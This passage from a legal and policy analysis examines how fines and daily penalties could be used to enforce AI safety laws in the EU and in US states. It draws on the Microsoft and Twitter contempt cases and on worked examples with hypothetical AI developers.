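The maximum for these payments is awkwardly worded as 5 per cent of "the average daily income or worldwide annual turnover" per day. Five per cent of annual turnover per day would add up to a full year's turnover in 20 days, so the legislators presumably meant average daily turnover. For Alder that is about €55 million, so the penalty could reach €2.7 million a day. After 219 days at that rate, the total would exceed the maximum fine for withholding the model.

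The AI Office may therefore prefer to seek access to a model through the product built on it. It can order a company to give access to its AI systems, and a chatbot doesn't work without its model. However, while running penalties can enforce submission to an investigation, the law doesn't specifically list access orders among the things they can enforce. Alder would also object that the AI Office was trying to avoid Article 92, which has its own procedure for examining models and its own fine. The amended text doesn't resolve the dispute. The AI Office couldn't use this route against a company that supplied only the model and left others to build the products.

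### The first requests

The duties in the model rules have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission waited a year before it began to enforce them. The AI Office promised that during that year it would treat companies that had signed the code of practice as acting in good faith, even if they had not yet implemented all of it. Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

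According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the AI Office still prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues, and to use its formal powers if these fail. Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reported on 26 August that the Commission had already sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the US, Europe and Asia. The requests covered safety, security and how the companies train their models, and followed several hacking incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

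A provider that doesn't answer these requests, or answers misleadingly, can be fined. The July amendments set different rules for AI systems. The AI Office can make a simple request, which a company may decline, or issue a formal decision that the company must comply with.

The Commission has not named the recipients. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that, according to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, some developers got no request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them. *More than 30 AI companies were covered*, a Ukrainian news report, adds that the Commission confirmed recent contacts with OpenAI and Anthropic about the cybersecurity risks of their models, but would not say whether either had received a request. The Commission may have sent formal requests to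 the companies it knew least about, in which case the list of recipients would be weak evidence of which models worry it most.

The reports from August and September mention no refusal, no fine and no demand for weights. The nearest thing to a dispute about access concerns Mythos, a model that Anthropic at first released only to selected organisations. Revelations about the model prompted a question to the Commission about whether it had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on advanced AI. Virkkunen replied that from August 2026 requests for information "and, where necessary, access to models will become mandatory". Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that Anthropic offered access to the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA.

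In the Mythos episode, therefore, Anthropic offered access voluntarily, at a time when the Commission could not have fined it for refusing. It made the offer to a cybersecurity agency, which does not enforce the AI Act, so the offer is weak evidence of how the company would respond to a decision under Article 92 that asked for weights. The episode would have tested the Act better if Anthropic had declined and no European customer had been using the model, because the Commission would then have had to show that the Act applied.

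Staffing is another limit. With 40 officials working on AI safety, there is little more than one for each company that received a request. That may be enough to read the replies, but thoroughly evaluating a single frontier model could occupy several of them for months. The Commission can appoint outside experts to do this if they are independent of the provider. It has to consider any contract an expert has had with any model provider in the previous 12 months, which could exclude many of the most experienced people.

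### Whether strict rules drive developers away

Critics of strict AI rules often warn that developers will leave. A company that finds the rules too costly can train its models and hire its researchers in another country, and launch its products there first. The strict country then loses jobs and investment, and its officials know less about the technology. If the models are dangerous, its people are still exposed to them, because a cyberattack can come from anywhere.

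Part of this argument fails against the EU AI Act. Moving its training run to Canada did not reduce Alder's duties under the Act, so the Act gave it no reason to move. Alder might move for cheaper electricity or more chips, but it would do that under any rules. The argument would be stronger against a law that required a licence for every large training run in Europe, because a developer could avoid that law by training elsewhere and still sell to Europeans.

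To escape the Act, a developer has to give up European sales of the model. It will do so only if complying costs more than those sales earn. For example, a developer that made a yearly profit of €1 per inhabitant would earn about €450 million from the EU's roughly 450 million people. If compliance cost €200 million a year, including the cost of launching later, the developer would stay. Most large developers are probably in this position, and a company's complaints about the rules are weak evidence that it would leave.

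A company that sells little in Europe, however, may reasonably decide to stay out of the market, because the fine depends on worldwide turnover. A developer with global sales of €20 billion and European profits of €100 million a year could lose six years of those profits to a single maximum fine. A developer can also keep selling in Europe but withhold its best model. Regulatory flight from the EU can therefore take the form of late launches and missing products, which are easier to overlook than an empty data centre.

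The United Kingdom has less bargaining power. In *From Turing to Tomorrow*, Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) write that it lacks the EU's power to shape markets, the US's direct influence over the AI industry, and China's economic weight. The UK has about 70 million people, so the same hypothetical developer would earn €70 million a year there. If British rules also cost €200 million to follow, the developer would leave the UK and stay in the EU.

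Britain could also lose AI development, as well as customers. Google DeepMind began in London, and Ritchie and colleagues count the country's AI researchers among its main strengths. They propose a regulator to oversee the development of the most advanced AI, whereas the UK has so far chosen to regulate how people use it. Unlike the EU Act, a duty based on where development happens would give Google a reason to move that work to California. Google might still stay, because researchers have homes and families, and a company that moves a laboratory may lose many of the people who made it valuable.

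The UK could reduce the risk by requiring little beyond what the EU already requires. A developer that has tested and documented its model for the EU might spend only €20 million more to satisfy a British regulator that accepted the same documents, and the developer would then have reason to stay for €70 million. This would tie British rules to European ones, which UK governments have generally tried to avoid since Brexit.

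## Fixed and repeat-violation penalties in US state laws

The three US states that regulate frontier AI developers cap fines at fixed amounts of $1 million to $3 million per violation, whereas the EU's maximum fine rises with a developer's turnover. California's law has been in force since January 2026, and those of New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have tied fines to the cost of training. The enacted fines are tiny compared with the cost of a frontier training run, but they may be large enough to make developers comply with the cheapest duties in these laws, such as publishing a safety document.

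### From a share of compute to a fixed sum

SB 1047, as reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), covered models trained using more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing power. Before training began, the developer had to secure the model, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol. The state's Attorney General could seek a fine of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the training compute for a first violation and up to 30 per cent for later ones. The bill valued compute at average cloud prices, so a developer could not reduce the maximum fine by citing the lower cost of using its own chips.

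These penalties, which Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* calls steep, applied only if the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. A developer that skipped the protocol but harmed nobody would usually have avoided the percentage fine, although the Attorney General could still have asked a court to order compliance.

SB 1047 also had two provisions aimed at developers that try to evade enforcement. Data-centre operators would have had to identify customers who used enough computing power to train a covered model, which could have revealed an undeclared training run. Courts could have made affiliated companies pay if a developer had arranged its corporate structure to avoid liability. The enacted state laws contain neither provision.

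California replaced the vetoed bill with SB 53, which applies mainly to "large frontier developers". According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), these are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, report serious incidents, and send the state summaries of any assessments of risks from internal use of their models. The maximum penalty is $1 million per breach. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, according to a California Legislature analysis.

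New York made a similar cut to its penalties. Its RAISE Act originally allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and let the Attorney General seek court orders (Counsel Stack, *N.Y. General Business § 1422*, 2026). The governor pushed for lower penalties (New York Law Journal, 2025). The amended law sets the limits at $1 million and $3 million and no longer mentions court orders (New York State Senate, *Section 1427*, 2026). The Attorney General might still seek an order under the state's general laws against illegal business conduct.

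Illinois copied New York's penalty amounts in SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed in July 2026. DLA Piper (2026) observes that Illinois generally chose the stronger version where the two earlier laws differed. Illinois also added a requirement for yearly independent audits, starting in 2028.

New York and Illinois also bar large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state until they have filed a disclosure statement and paid a share of the regulator's costs. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. This requirement is closer to registration than to licensing, because neither law gives officials the power to refuse permission after reviewing the model. The New York State Senate's *Section 1428* (2026) and the Illinois text both set the fine for not filing at $1,000 a day.

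| Law | Status | Maximum fine | Main triggers | Enforcer | On a $500 million run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Vetoed in 2024 | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | A violation that causes harm or theft, or imminently threatens public safety | Attorney General | $50 million, then $150 million |
| SB 53 (California) | In force since 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation | Missing or inadequate document, false statement, unreported incident, breach of own framework | Attorney General | $1 million each time |
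| RAISE Act (New York) | In force from 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million | As in SB 53 | Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million |
| RAISE Act, filing duty | In force from 1 January 2027 | $1,000 a day | No disclosure statement, or false information in it | Office in the Department of Financial Services | $365,000 a year |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | In force from 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million | As in SB 53, and failure to have an audit | Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million |
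| SB 315, filing duty | In force from 1 January 2027 | $1,000 a day | As in New York | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security | $365,000 a year |

### Developers that the fines miss

The million-dollar fines in all three enacted laws apply only to large developers. Suppose a start-up has raised $2 billion from investors, had revenue of $50 million last year and spent $500 million on a training run. It must publish a short report when it releases the model and tell the state about serious incidents, but the Attorney General cannot fine it under these provisions for failing to do so. SB 1047 would have covered this start-up because its definition had no revenue test. New York's original definition of a large developer also depended on compute, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Adding a revenue test spares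 small companies some paperwork, but it also exempts a well-funded newcomer from these fines, even if its first model is dangerous.

None of these laws expressly entitles state officials to see a model's weights. A developer therefore does not violate California's SB 53 by refusing to show its weights to the state's Attorney General, and the penalties for withholding in these states apply mostly to documents. Illinois comes closest to granting access, because auditors there may see everything they reasonably need to check compliance. However, the developer chooses and pays the auditors, and the state receives a redacted copy of their report.

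### Moving the cluster out of state

Suppose Cedar, a San Francisco AI company with $5 billion in revenue, plans to spend $500 million on computing power for a training run. If an Nvidia H100 rents for $2.50 an hour, that buys 200 million hours, or about 2.9 × 10^26 FLOP at 40 per cent of the chip's rated speed. Cedar moves the run from a data centre in California to one in Texas and sells the finished model throughout the United States.

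SB 53 still applies to Cedar after the move, because the law's definition of a frontier developer does not depend on where training happened, and Cedar still has its headquarters and customers in California. Keeping the model internal would not exempt Cedar either, because its framework must cover the risks of internal use. In this respect, SB 53 is harder to avoid than the EU AI Act, whose duties mostly begin when a model reaches the market. SB 1047 would probably have covered Cedar too. Foley & Lardner (2024) read a draft of that bill as applying to companies that trained covered models in California or provided them there.

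New York's RAISE Act defines its reach more explicitly, applying to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state (New York State Senate, *S. 8828*). Cedar is covered if it sells the model in New York, and possibly if a team in Manhattan writes some of the training code. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the law as covering developers that make their models available in New York, but the statute's wording is broader. Illinois uses similar wording for its filing duty and sets no territorial limit on its other requirements.

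To escape all three laws, Cedar would have to move its headquarters and stop serving three states with more than a fifth of the US population. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that these laws have in effect become a national standard because frontier developers will operate in those states anyway.

A cluster's location matters much more for a company that sells nothing. If a developer based in Austin trains a model in Texas and uses it only there, New York's law does not apply. If it moves the training to a data centre in Buffalo, the model is developed in New York, and the law applies even though no customer uses the model.

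### How far a state can reach

The US Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce. Courts infer that states may not discriminate against that commerce or burden it excessively, a principle known as the dormant Commerce Clause. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* suggests that New York's territorial clause could help the law survive a challenge under this principle. California's law has no such clause.

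Recent case law is fairly favourable to the states. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although farmers elsewhere raise almost all the pork Californians eat. The Court refused to strike down a state law merely because it changes how businesses in other states operate. Illinois can therefore probably require an audit from a company that sells its model in Chicago, wherever the company trained it.

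California would have a weaker case for fining the Austin company over a model that never left Texas, because the Court treated laws differently if they directly regulate out-of-state transactions with no connection to the state. A California court would also need jurisdiction over the company, which usually means the company must be based in California or have dealings there that relate to the claim. The Constitution would therefore offer little protection to a developer that moves only its chips, but it would help one that moves everything and stays out of California's market.

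### What the fines deter

Suppose Cedar's published framework promises three months of safety testing before a release, and Cedar would gain $100 million by skipping the tests. A fine would deter Cedar only if the amount multiplied by the chance of paying it exceeded that gain. SB 53 caps the fine for breaking this promise at $1 million. Once Illinois's framework duty applies in 2028, fines for a first violation in all three states would add up to $3 million, or 0.6 per cent of the training run's cost.

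SB 1047 would have come closer to deterring Cedar, but only if the breach had caused harm or an imminent threat. A first fine of up to $50 million would still have been less than Cedar's gain from the breach. A second fine of up to $150 million would have deterred Cedar if the chance of paying the full amount were above two-thirds.

A compute-indexed fine deters large and small runs equally well if the gain from a breach grows with the size of the run. Let C be the cost of the training compute, and suppose a breach is worth a share g of that cost. With a probability p of paying the maximum, a first fine under SB 1047 deters when p × 0.1C > gC, that is, when

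p > 10g.

To deter a breach worth 5 per cent of the compute cost, or $25 million for Cedar, the chance of paying the fine must exceed one half. If the breach is worth more than 10 per cent, the fine would not deter it even if payment were certain. With a later fine of 30 per cent, the chance of paying would need to be only about one in six to deter the 5 per cent breach.

The state fines work better when compliance is cheap and a breach is easy to see. If writing and publishing its framework would cost Cedar $200,000, a $1 million fine gives Cedar a financial reason to comply as long as the chance of paying it is above 20 per cent. A chance that high is plausible because the Attorney General can check Cedar's website for the framework.

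The fine for not filing a disclosure statement is weaker, at $1,000 a day. After 1,000 days, Cedar would owe New York only $1 million in these fines, plus its unpaid share of the regulator's costs. Cedar would probably file anyway because filing is so easy, but a company trying to hide a training run is unlikely to file just to avoid the fine.

Illinois's audits should raise the chance of discovering that Cedar skipped its tests. But even if that chance rises from 10 to 90 per cent, the expected first fine rises only from $100,000 to $900,000. Cedar may care more about the public summary of the audit, which its customers and investors can read.

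### When the first breach is the one that matters

A higher fine for later violations is useful against a company that repeatedly breaks the same rule. Suppose an audit in Illinois costs a developer $2 million a year, and the developer is certain to be fined for skipping it. The first fine is $1 million, so skipping the audit saves $1 million. The second fine is $3 million, which cancels that saving, and from the third year onward the developer loses money overall.

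The multiplier does not deter Cedar, however, if one breach gets it everything it wants. If Cedar skips the promised tests once, releases a model worth $100 million more as a result, and complies from then on, it never faces the $3 million fine. The same is true if an untested model causes a disaster on its first day. The first fine has to be large enough to deter these breaches. SB 1047's 30 per cent rate had the same limitation, although its first fine was 50 times higher for a run of this size.

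The effect of a multiplier also depends on how a court counts violations. Large developers must send New York a summary of their internal-use risk assessments every three months, unless they agree on a different schedule with the state. Suppose Cedar carries out the assessments but sends none of the eight summaries due over two years. If a court treats this as one continuing violation, the maximum penalty is $1 million. If it counts each missing summary as a separate violation, the maximum is $22 million in New York, compared with $8 million for the same conduct in California. If it counts each day of the two years, the New York maximum would be about $2.2 billion.

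A court is unlikely to treat each day as a separate violation, because the legislators wrote a separate daily penalty for companies that don't file disclosure statements, which suggests that they knew how to impose one. Treating each summary as a violation seems more natural, since the law punishes a failure to transmit "a compliant document". However, the RAISE Act does not define "subsequent", so Cedar could argue that a violation is subsequent only if it follows a court's finding on an earlier one. All eight would then count as first violations, and New York's maximum would also be $8 million. A similar dispute could arise if Cedar released three versions of one model without a report, because the duty covers both new models and "substantially modified" versions.

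Cedar might avoid the question by not doing the assessments, because the duty is to send a summary of "any assessment". That would probably break its own framework, but it might count as a single violation.

### Low caps or fines that scale

Defenders of low penalty caps argue that the caps are high enough to make companies take compliance seriously. Data Privacy + Security Insider's *AI at the Frontier* (2025) calls $1 million "a high ceiling" that is likely to encourage compliance and good record-keeping. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* points to another consequence, the loss of goodwill among people who use AI. Cedar might lose several large customers, each worth more than the fine, if a lawsuit accused it of lying about catastrophic risk. This deterrent depends on the developer having a public reputation to protect, so it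 is weaker against a company with no customers.

Low penalty caps also suit laws that let developers write their own rules. SB 53 requires Cedar to describe its approach to safety testing but does not specify how much testing Cedar must do. If breaking a promise to test for three months could cost $150 million, Cedar's lawyers would advise it to promise only to do the testing it considered appropriate. A $1 million fine gives Cedar less reason to weaken its framework, but also less reason to follow it.

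Another argument is that high fines could drive companies out of the state. As with the EU AI Act, this is not very persuasive for a company like Cedar that wants to keep its customers. It is more persuasive for a young company choosing where to put its headquarters, especially one that does not plan to sell anything.

The argument for percentage fines is that a $1 million fine would barely affect a developer able to spend $500 million on a training run. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee defended SB 1047's duties as "not onerous", partly because they applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. A company that can spend that much on training can usually afford to comply, and a percentage fine gives it a financial reason to do so.

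Compute and revenue each have drawbacks as a base for the fine. A compute-based fine can be calculated even for a start-up that has never made a sale. But if algorithmic progress halves the compute needed for a given performance every nine months, then after nine months Cedar could train an equally capable model for $250 million at constant prices, and its maximum first fine would fall from $50 million to $25 million. After another nine months, an equally capable model would need less than 10^26 operations, so the law would no longer cover it. A revenue-based fine does not shrink in this way, but it would be close to zero for the start-up.

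Low fines therefore seem reasonable for late reports and missing web pages, where the developer gains little and the state can easily see the breach. They are a poor choice for a developer that skips promised safeguards on a valuable model. The state laws apply the same cap to both, so a court can reduce the fine for a minor breach but cannot exceed the cap for a serious one.

### Federal pre-emption

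Congress could end these state fines by passing a federal law that overrides, or pre-empts, state law. The Trump administration has been asking for this, and in March 2026 it told Congress that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). States could still enforce general laws on fraud and child protection, but they would probably lose their rules on how companies build frontier models.

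The president has limited power to override state AI laws without Congress, which alone can pre-empt them by statute. A December 2025 executive order directed the Commerce Department to withhold some federal broadband funding from states whose AI laws it considered onerous. The Senate had previously rejected a broad pre-emption proposal by 99 to 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026).

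The most detailed attempt at pre-emption so far is the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that it would bar states from regulating AI development for three years but let them regulate its use. Large developers would need an independent audit every six months and could face fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. Pre-emption on these terms would make defiance much more expensive. If Cedar refused an audit for 100 days, it could owe $100 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in Illinois. The federal requirements and the broadest limits on the states would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them.

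Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. If the draft has not become law before the new, Democratic-controlled Congress meets in January 2027, supporters will have to start again. Lau, Frame and colleagues think states may now move faster than Congress (*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). On 10 November, Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424* (2026) still listed New York's law as taking effect on 1 January.

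Supporters of pre-emption say that companies cannot efficiently follow differing state rules. This is a better argument against the many state laws on how businesses use AI than against the frontier laws, which use nearly the same definitions and require largely the same documents. A more convincing reason for a federal law is that it could impose the same duties on both Cedar and the Austin company that sells nothing outside Texas, so neither could escape them by moving a data centre or headquarters to another state.

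## Fines that grow until the party complies

The federal draft's daily fines would give a developer a reason to end a breach it has already begun, which the state caps cannot do. The European Commission used daily penalties against Microsoft from 2005 to 2007, and a US court used them against Twitter in 2023. Both companies had withheld information and eventually handed it over.

### The condition for compliance

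Let b be what a developer gains from one more day of refusal, f the fine for that day, and p the probability that it will have to pay. A developer that cares only about money complies when

pf > b.

If refusing is worth $3 million a day to the developer and there is a 75 per cent chance it will have to pay the fine, the fine must exceed $4 million a day to make refusing unprofitable. Fines already owed affect the decision only if the authority offers to reduce them in return for compliance, because otherwise the developer owes them whatever it does.

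A developer may gain little from each extra day of refusal, even when complying would be expensive. Suppose opening its weights to inspectors would cost it $5 billion, because it expects its methods to leak. Refusing for one more day only postpones that loss, and at a discount rate of 10 per cent a year the delay is worth about $1.4 million. A fine of $2 million a day, if certain to be imposed, would therefore be enough to make the developer comply, provided it believes the authority will never give up. If it expects the authority to drop the matter after a year, it would rather pay $730 million in fines than lose $5 billion.

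### Microsoft's interface documents

In March 2004 the European Commission found that Microsoft had abused its dominant position. It fined the company €497 million and ordered it to disclose the technical information that rivals needed to make their servers work with Windows. Microsoft asked an EU court to suspend the order and lost, but its documentation remained incomplete despite the fine.

In November 2005 the European Commission warned Microsoft that it would face penalties of up to €2 million a day from 15 December. In July 2006 it imposed a penalty of €280.5 million, or €1.5 million for each of 187 days (European Commission, *Commission imposes penalty payment of €280.5 million on Microsoft for continued non-compliance*, 2006). It reserved the other €0.5 million a day for a separate complaint about the terms on which Microsoft offered the information. It also raised the maximum daily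 penalty to €3 million from 31 July, although it would need a new decision to collect more.

That decision came in February 2008, for €899 million. RTÉ's *EU fine* describes it as the sum of daily fines from 21 June 2006 to 21 October 2007. The average over those 488 days was about €1.84 million a day, well below the threatened rate. This time the breach was that Microsoft had not offered the information at "reasonable and non-discriminatory" rates, according to Van Bael & Bellis' *General Court issues judgment on Microsoft compliance case*.

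The General Court cut the sum to €860 million in 2012 because the Commission had allowed Microsoft to restrict the distribution of some open-source products until September 2007 (Agence Europe, *2008 Microsoft penalty payment upheld but reduced*, 2012). The two payments still totalled €1.14 billion, more than twice the original fine.

It is hard to tell how much the daily fines contributed to the result. The Commission accepted in October 2007 that Microsoft was complying, some 22 months after the fines began. But Microsoft had lost its appeal against the 2004 decision only a month earlier, as DW reports. Until then, Microsoft could hope to escape the fines altogether, so losing the appeal raised p sharply without changing f.

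The first rate was also low, and in hindsight it seems to have been too low to make Microsoft comply. DW puts Microsoft's 2006 revenue at €29.7 billion, or about €81 million a day, so €1.5 million was less than 2 per cent of daily sales. The competition commissioner, Neelie Kroes, said she had shown restraint and sought to do no more than necessary to make Microsoft comply, according to The Irish Times' *EU fines Microsoft €280m*.

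By the time the Commission fixed the 2008 payment, Microsoft had been complying for four months, so it could no longer change the company's behaviour in this case. Agence Europe's *Commission imposes penalty payments on Microsoft* says such payments aim to change behaviour immediately. Kramler (2012), a Commission competition official, interprets the court's judgment as giving them the same purpose as ordinary fines, which is to deter and to prevent repetition. The two views are compatible because the threat of payment puts pressure on a company while it refuses to comply, and collecting the money afterwards makes the next company take the threat seriously.

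### Twitter's three days

In January 2023 a federal court in Washington issued a warrant for data from Donald Trump's Twitter account and ordered Twitter not to tell anyone about it. According to the appeals court's opinion, *In re Sealed Case* (Pan, 2023), Twitter did not dispute the warrant but refused to hand over the data until a judge had ruled on the secrecy order. It missed the deadline of 27 January.

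On 7 February the district court held Twitter in contempt and gave it until 5 p.m. that day to comply. If Twitter missed the deadline, it would owe $50,000 for the first day, and the daily fine would double each day after that. Twitter sent some of the data on time but did not finish until 8:06 p.m. on 9 February. The court counted three days and fined it $350,000 ($50,000 + $100,000 + $200,000).

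The court was using civil contempt, a power to pressure someone who is disobeying its order. Pan describes three steps. First, the court issues an order. Second, if the party disobeys, the court finds it in contempt and threatens a specific penalty unless it complies by a certain date. Third, the court imposes the penalty, but only if the party misses that date. The violation must be proved by clear and convincing evidence, and the penalty must be designed to secure compliance rather than to punish.

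Twitter argued that it had acted in good faith and could not have worked faster after 7 February. The appeals court rejected this because Twitter had received the warrant on 19 January but raised many of its questions about what the warrant covered only after the final deadline. A developer that first reports technical difficulties on the day its weights are due could expect a court to reject a similar argument.

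The case shows that a court can act within days, but it is less informative about how to coerce a company determined to refuse. Twitter's real objection was to the secrecy order, and its lawyer had already told the judge that the company was ready to produce the data. Twitter probably gained very little from the last two days of delay.

### Flat and doubling schedules

A flat fine works only if the authority correctly estimates what the developer gains each day by refusing to comply, whereas a fine that keeps doubling eventually exceeds that gain, whatever it is. If payment is certain, a fine that starts at $50,000 and doubles daily exceeds a gain of $1 million a day on the sixth day and a gain of $10 million a day on the ninth. Underestimating the gain tenfold therefore delays the authority by only three days. A flat fine of $2 million a day would exceed the smaller gain but never the larger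 one.

| Length of refusal | $2 million a day | $50,000, doubling daily | The same, capped at $2 million a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | $6 million | $350,000 | $350,000 |
| 10 days | $20 million | $51 million | $11 million |
| 20 days | $40 million | $52 billion | $31 million |
| 1 year | $730 million | More than anyone could pay | $721 million |

But doubling soon produces absurd sums. Twitter had recently sold for over $40 billion, and its total fines would have exceeded that on the twentieth day. After about a month, as Twitter pointed out on appeal, it would have owed more than the world's gross domestic product. No court would expect to collect that much, so p falls as f rises. A company that already owes more than it owns also has no financial reason to avoid another day's fine.

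Pan writes that a doubling schedule "generally would be improper without an upper limit". The appeals court upheld this one because Twitter had never objected to the formula and the final sum was reasonable for a company of its size. Another court would be wise to include a cap, as in the last column of the table. The schedule would then still start with small fines for a party that is merely slow. But the court would have to set the cap above the party's daily gain, so it would again have to guess what that gain is.

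### Ceilings on the daily rate

EU law caps these fines at a percentage of the company's turnover. According to Pinsent Masons, the penalty on Microsoft was the first under a rule allowing up to 5 per cent of sales. The newer Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest digital platforms, allows the Commission to impose daily payments of up to 5 per cent of a company's average daily worldwide turnover. The Commission can use these payments to make the company answer a formal request for information, submit to an inspection, or give access to its data, algorithms and information about testing. The Digital Services Act, also newer, covers illegal content and other risks on online services. It allows similar payments, also capped at 5 per cent, against very large platforms and search engines that withhold information or refuse an inspection.

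Neither law gives the Commission a general right to inspect AI models, and the AI Act has no daily penalty for withholding one. If a platform built a model into its search engine, the Commission might argue that the "algorithms" it can examine under the Digital Markets Act include the model's weights. But the Commission would have to connect the request to the platform's duties under that Act, which mostly concern competition.

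Daily payments capped at 5 per cent of average daily turnover cost a company at most 5 per cent of its annual turnover over a full year, which is too little to make a company comply if it gains more by refusing. Alder, the AI company with a turnover of €20 billion, gained €1 billion a year by keeping its weights from the Commission. Even if the Commission could impose daily payments for this, the maximum would only match Alder's gain, so refusing would be profitable if there were any chance that Alder would not have to pay. For a start-up with €50 million in sales and billions from investors, the ceiling would be about €6,800 a day.

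American courts have no such percentage limit, but the fines they have imposed are modest. Pan cites $50,000 a day against a state-owned company and against multi-billion-dollar banks, and $25,000 a day against a company with annual profits of $190 million. A fine of $50,000 a day comes to about $18 million a year, which a frontier developer could easily afford. To coerce one, a court would have to impose a much larger fine than in these precedents and explain why that amount was necessary.

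### Parties that cannot comply or cannot be reached

US courts accept a present inability to comply as a defence to civil contempt, because a fine can't make anyone do the impossible. In *United States v. Rylander* (1983), the Supreme Court held that a party raising this defence must produce some evidence that it can't comply. A developer could claim that a foreign subsidiary held the only copy of the weights, or that another country's law forbade it to share them. The court would then ask whether the developer controlled the subsidiary, and perhaps whether it had moved the weights there to avoid the order.

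The developer could also delete the weights. Fines could not then force it to hand them over, though it might be punished for destroying evidence. A developer that fears inspection more than losing its model therefore has a reason to delete the weights. The authority should obtain an order to preserve them before it starts imposing fines. In the Twitter case, before the dispute reached a judge, the company's lawyer had confirmed that the account's available data was safe.

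Growing fines also work only if the developer has assets or business within the court's reach. Twitter paid its $350,000 into a court account after two courts had refused to postpone payment, and with its offices and customers in the United States, it could hardly have done otherwise. A developer with no assets or business there can let the debt grow. An American judge can also jail someone for civil contempt until they comply, but only if that person is within reach, as was also true of China's exit bans on the founders of Manus.

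### A developer ordered to open its weights

Suppose a US law gave an agency the right to inspect model weights, and Cedar, the San Francisco developer, refused. The agency would ask a court to order access, and if Cedar still refused, the court could threaten a daily fine. Cedar earns $3 million a day from the model and expects the inspection to end its sales. At $1 million a day, the minimum in S. 2938, Cedar would keep refusing because it would still make $2 million a day. If the court instead started at $1 million and doubled the fine daily up to a cap of $10 million, the fine would reach $4 million on the third day, more than Cedar earns from the model. Cedar has large assets in California, so p is close to 1, and Cedar should give in by then.

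A fine that grows until Cedar complies suits this refusal well. Cedar has the weights and could give officials access within hours, and until it does, they remain uninformed about the model.

The court still has to determine when Cedar has complied so that it can stop the fine. Both Microsoft and Twitter handed over incomplete material before they fully complied, and Cedar might do the same by offering an earlier, less capable version of the model. An evaluator could ask that version and the one Cedar's customers use the same questions, then compare the answers. If Cedar had never released the model, there would be no public version to compare. The Commission relied on a monitoring trustee and outside technical advisers to judge Microsoft's documents, and a court would probably need similar help to judge weights.

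The wording of the order also matters more in the Washington appeals court than in the General Court in Luxembourg. The appeals court stressed that the warrant against Twitter was clear and unambiguous. Competition Bulletin's *"Imprecise legal concepts" are no excuse* (2012) explains that the General Court did not let Microsoft excuse itself by pointing to the vagueness of "reasonable" terms. An American order against Cedar should therefore name the model, the type of access and the deadline, because an order for "adequate access" would lead to months of argument.

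### A training run already finished abroad

Suppose the law also required a licence for any training run above 10^26 FLOP, and Cedar completed a 25-week run of that size in Malaysia without applying. A fine of $1 million for each day of unlicensed training would reach $175 million and stop growing when the run ended. If officials discovered the run a month later, the fine would in effect be a lump sum, because nothing Cedar did next could reduce it.

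Cedar can't untrain the model, but an authority can still order it, for example, to stop using the model, open the weights or delete them, and can enforce that order with a running penalty. The penalty works best for an order to open the weights, because officials can see whether Cedar has complied. It is harder for them to confirm that Cedar has deleted the weights or stopped using the model internally, so they might end the fine too early.

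The law could also fine Cedar for each day that it failed to report the run. But officials can't press Cedar to report a run they don't know about, so the debt would build up unnoticed. After a year Cedar would owe $365 million, which would give an executive considering coming forward a strong reason to stay quiet. The authority could reduce this problem by promising to waive most of the debt for companies that report themselves. The Digital Markets Act already allows the Commission to set a lower final sum once a company has complied.

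None of this helps much if Cedar has moved its headquarters, staff and money abroad as well, and sells nothing in the United States.

### The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic

Governments can also pressure a developer without fining it. In 2026 the US Defense Department was using Anthropic's model, Claude, under terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The department wanted permission for "all lawful uses", and it threatened both to compel Anthropic and to exclude it.

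According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic on 24 February that it had until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it didn't, the department would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from government work, or might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide its services without the restrictions.

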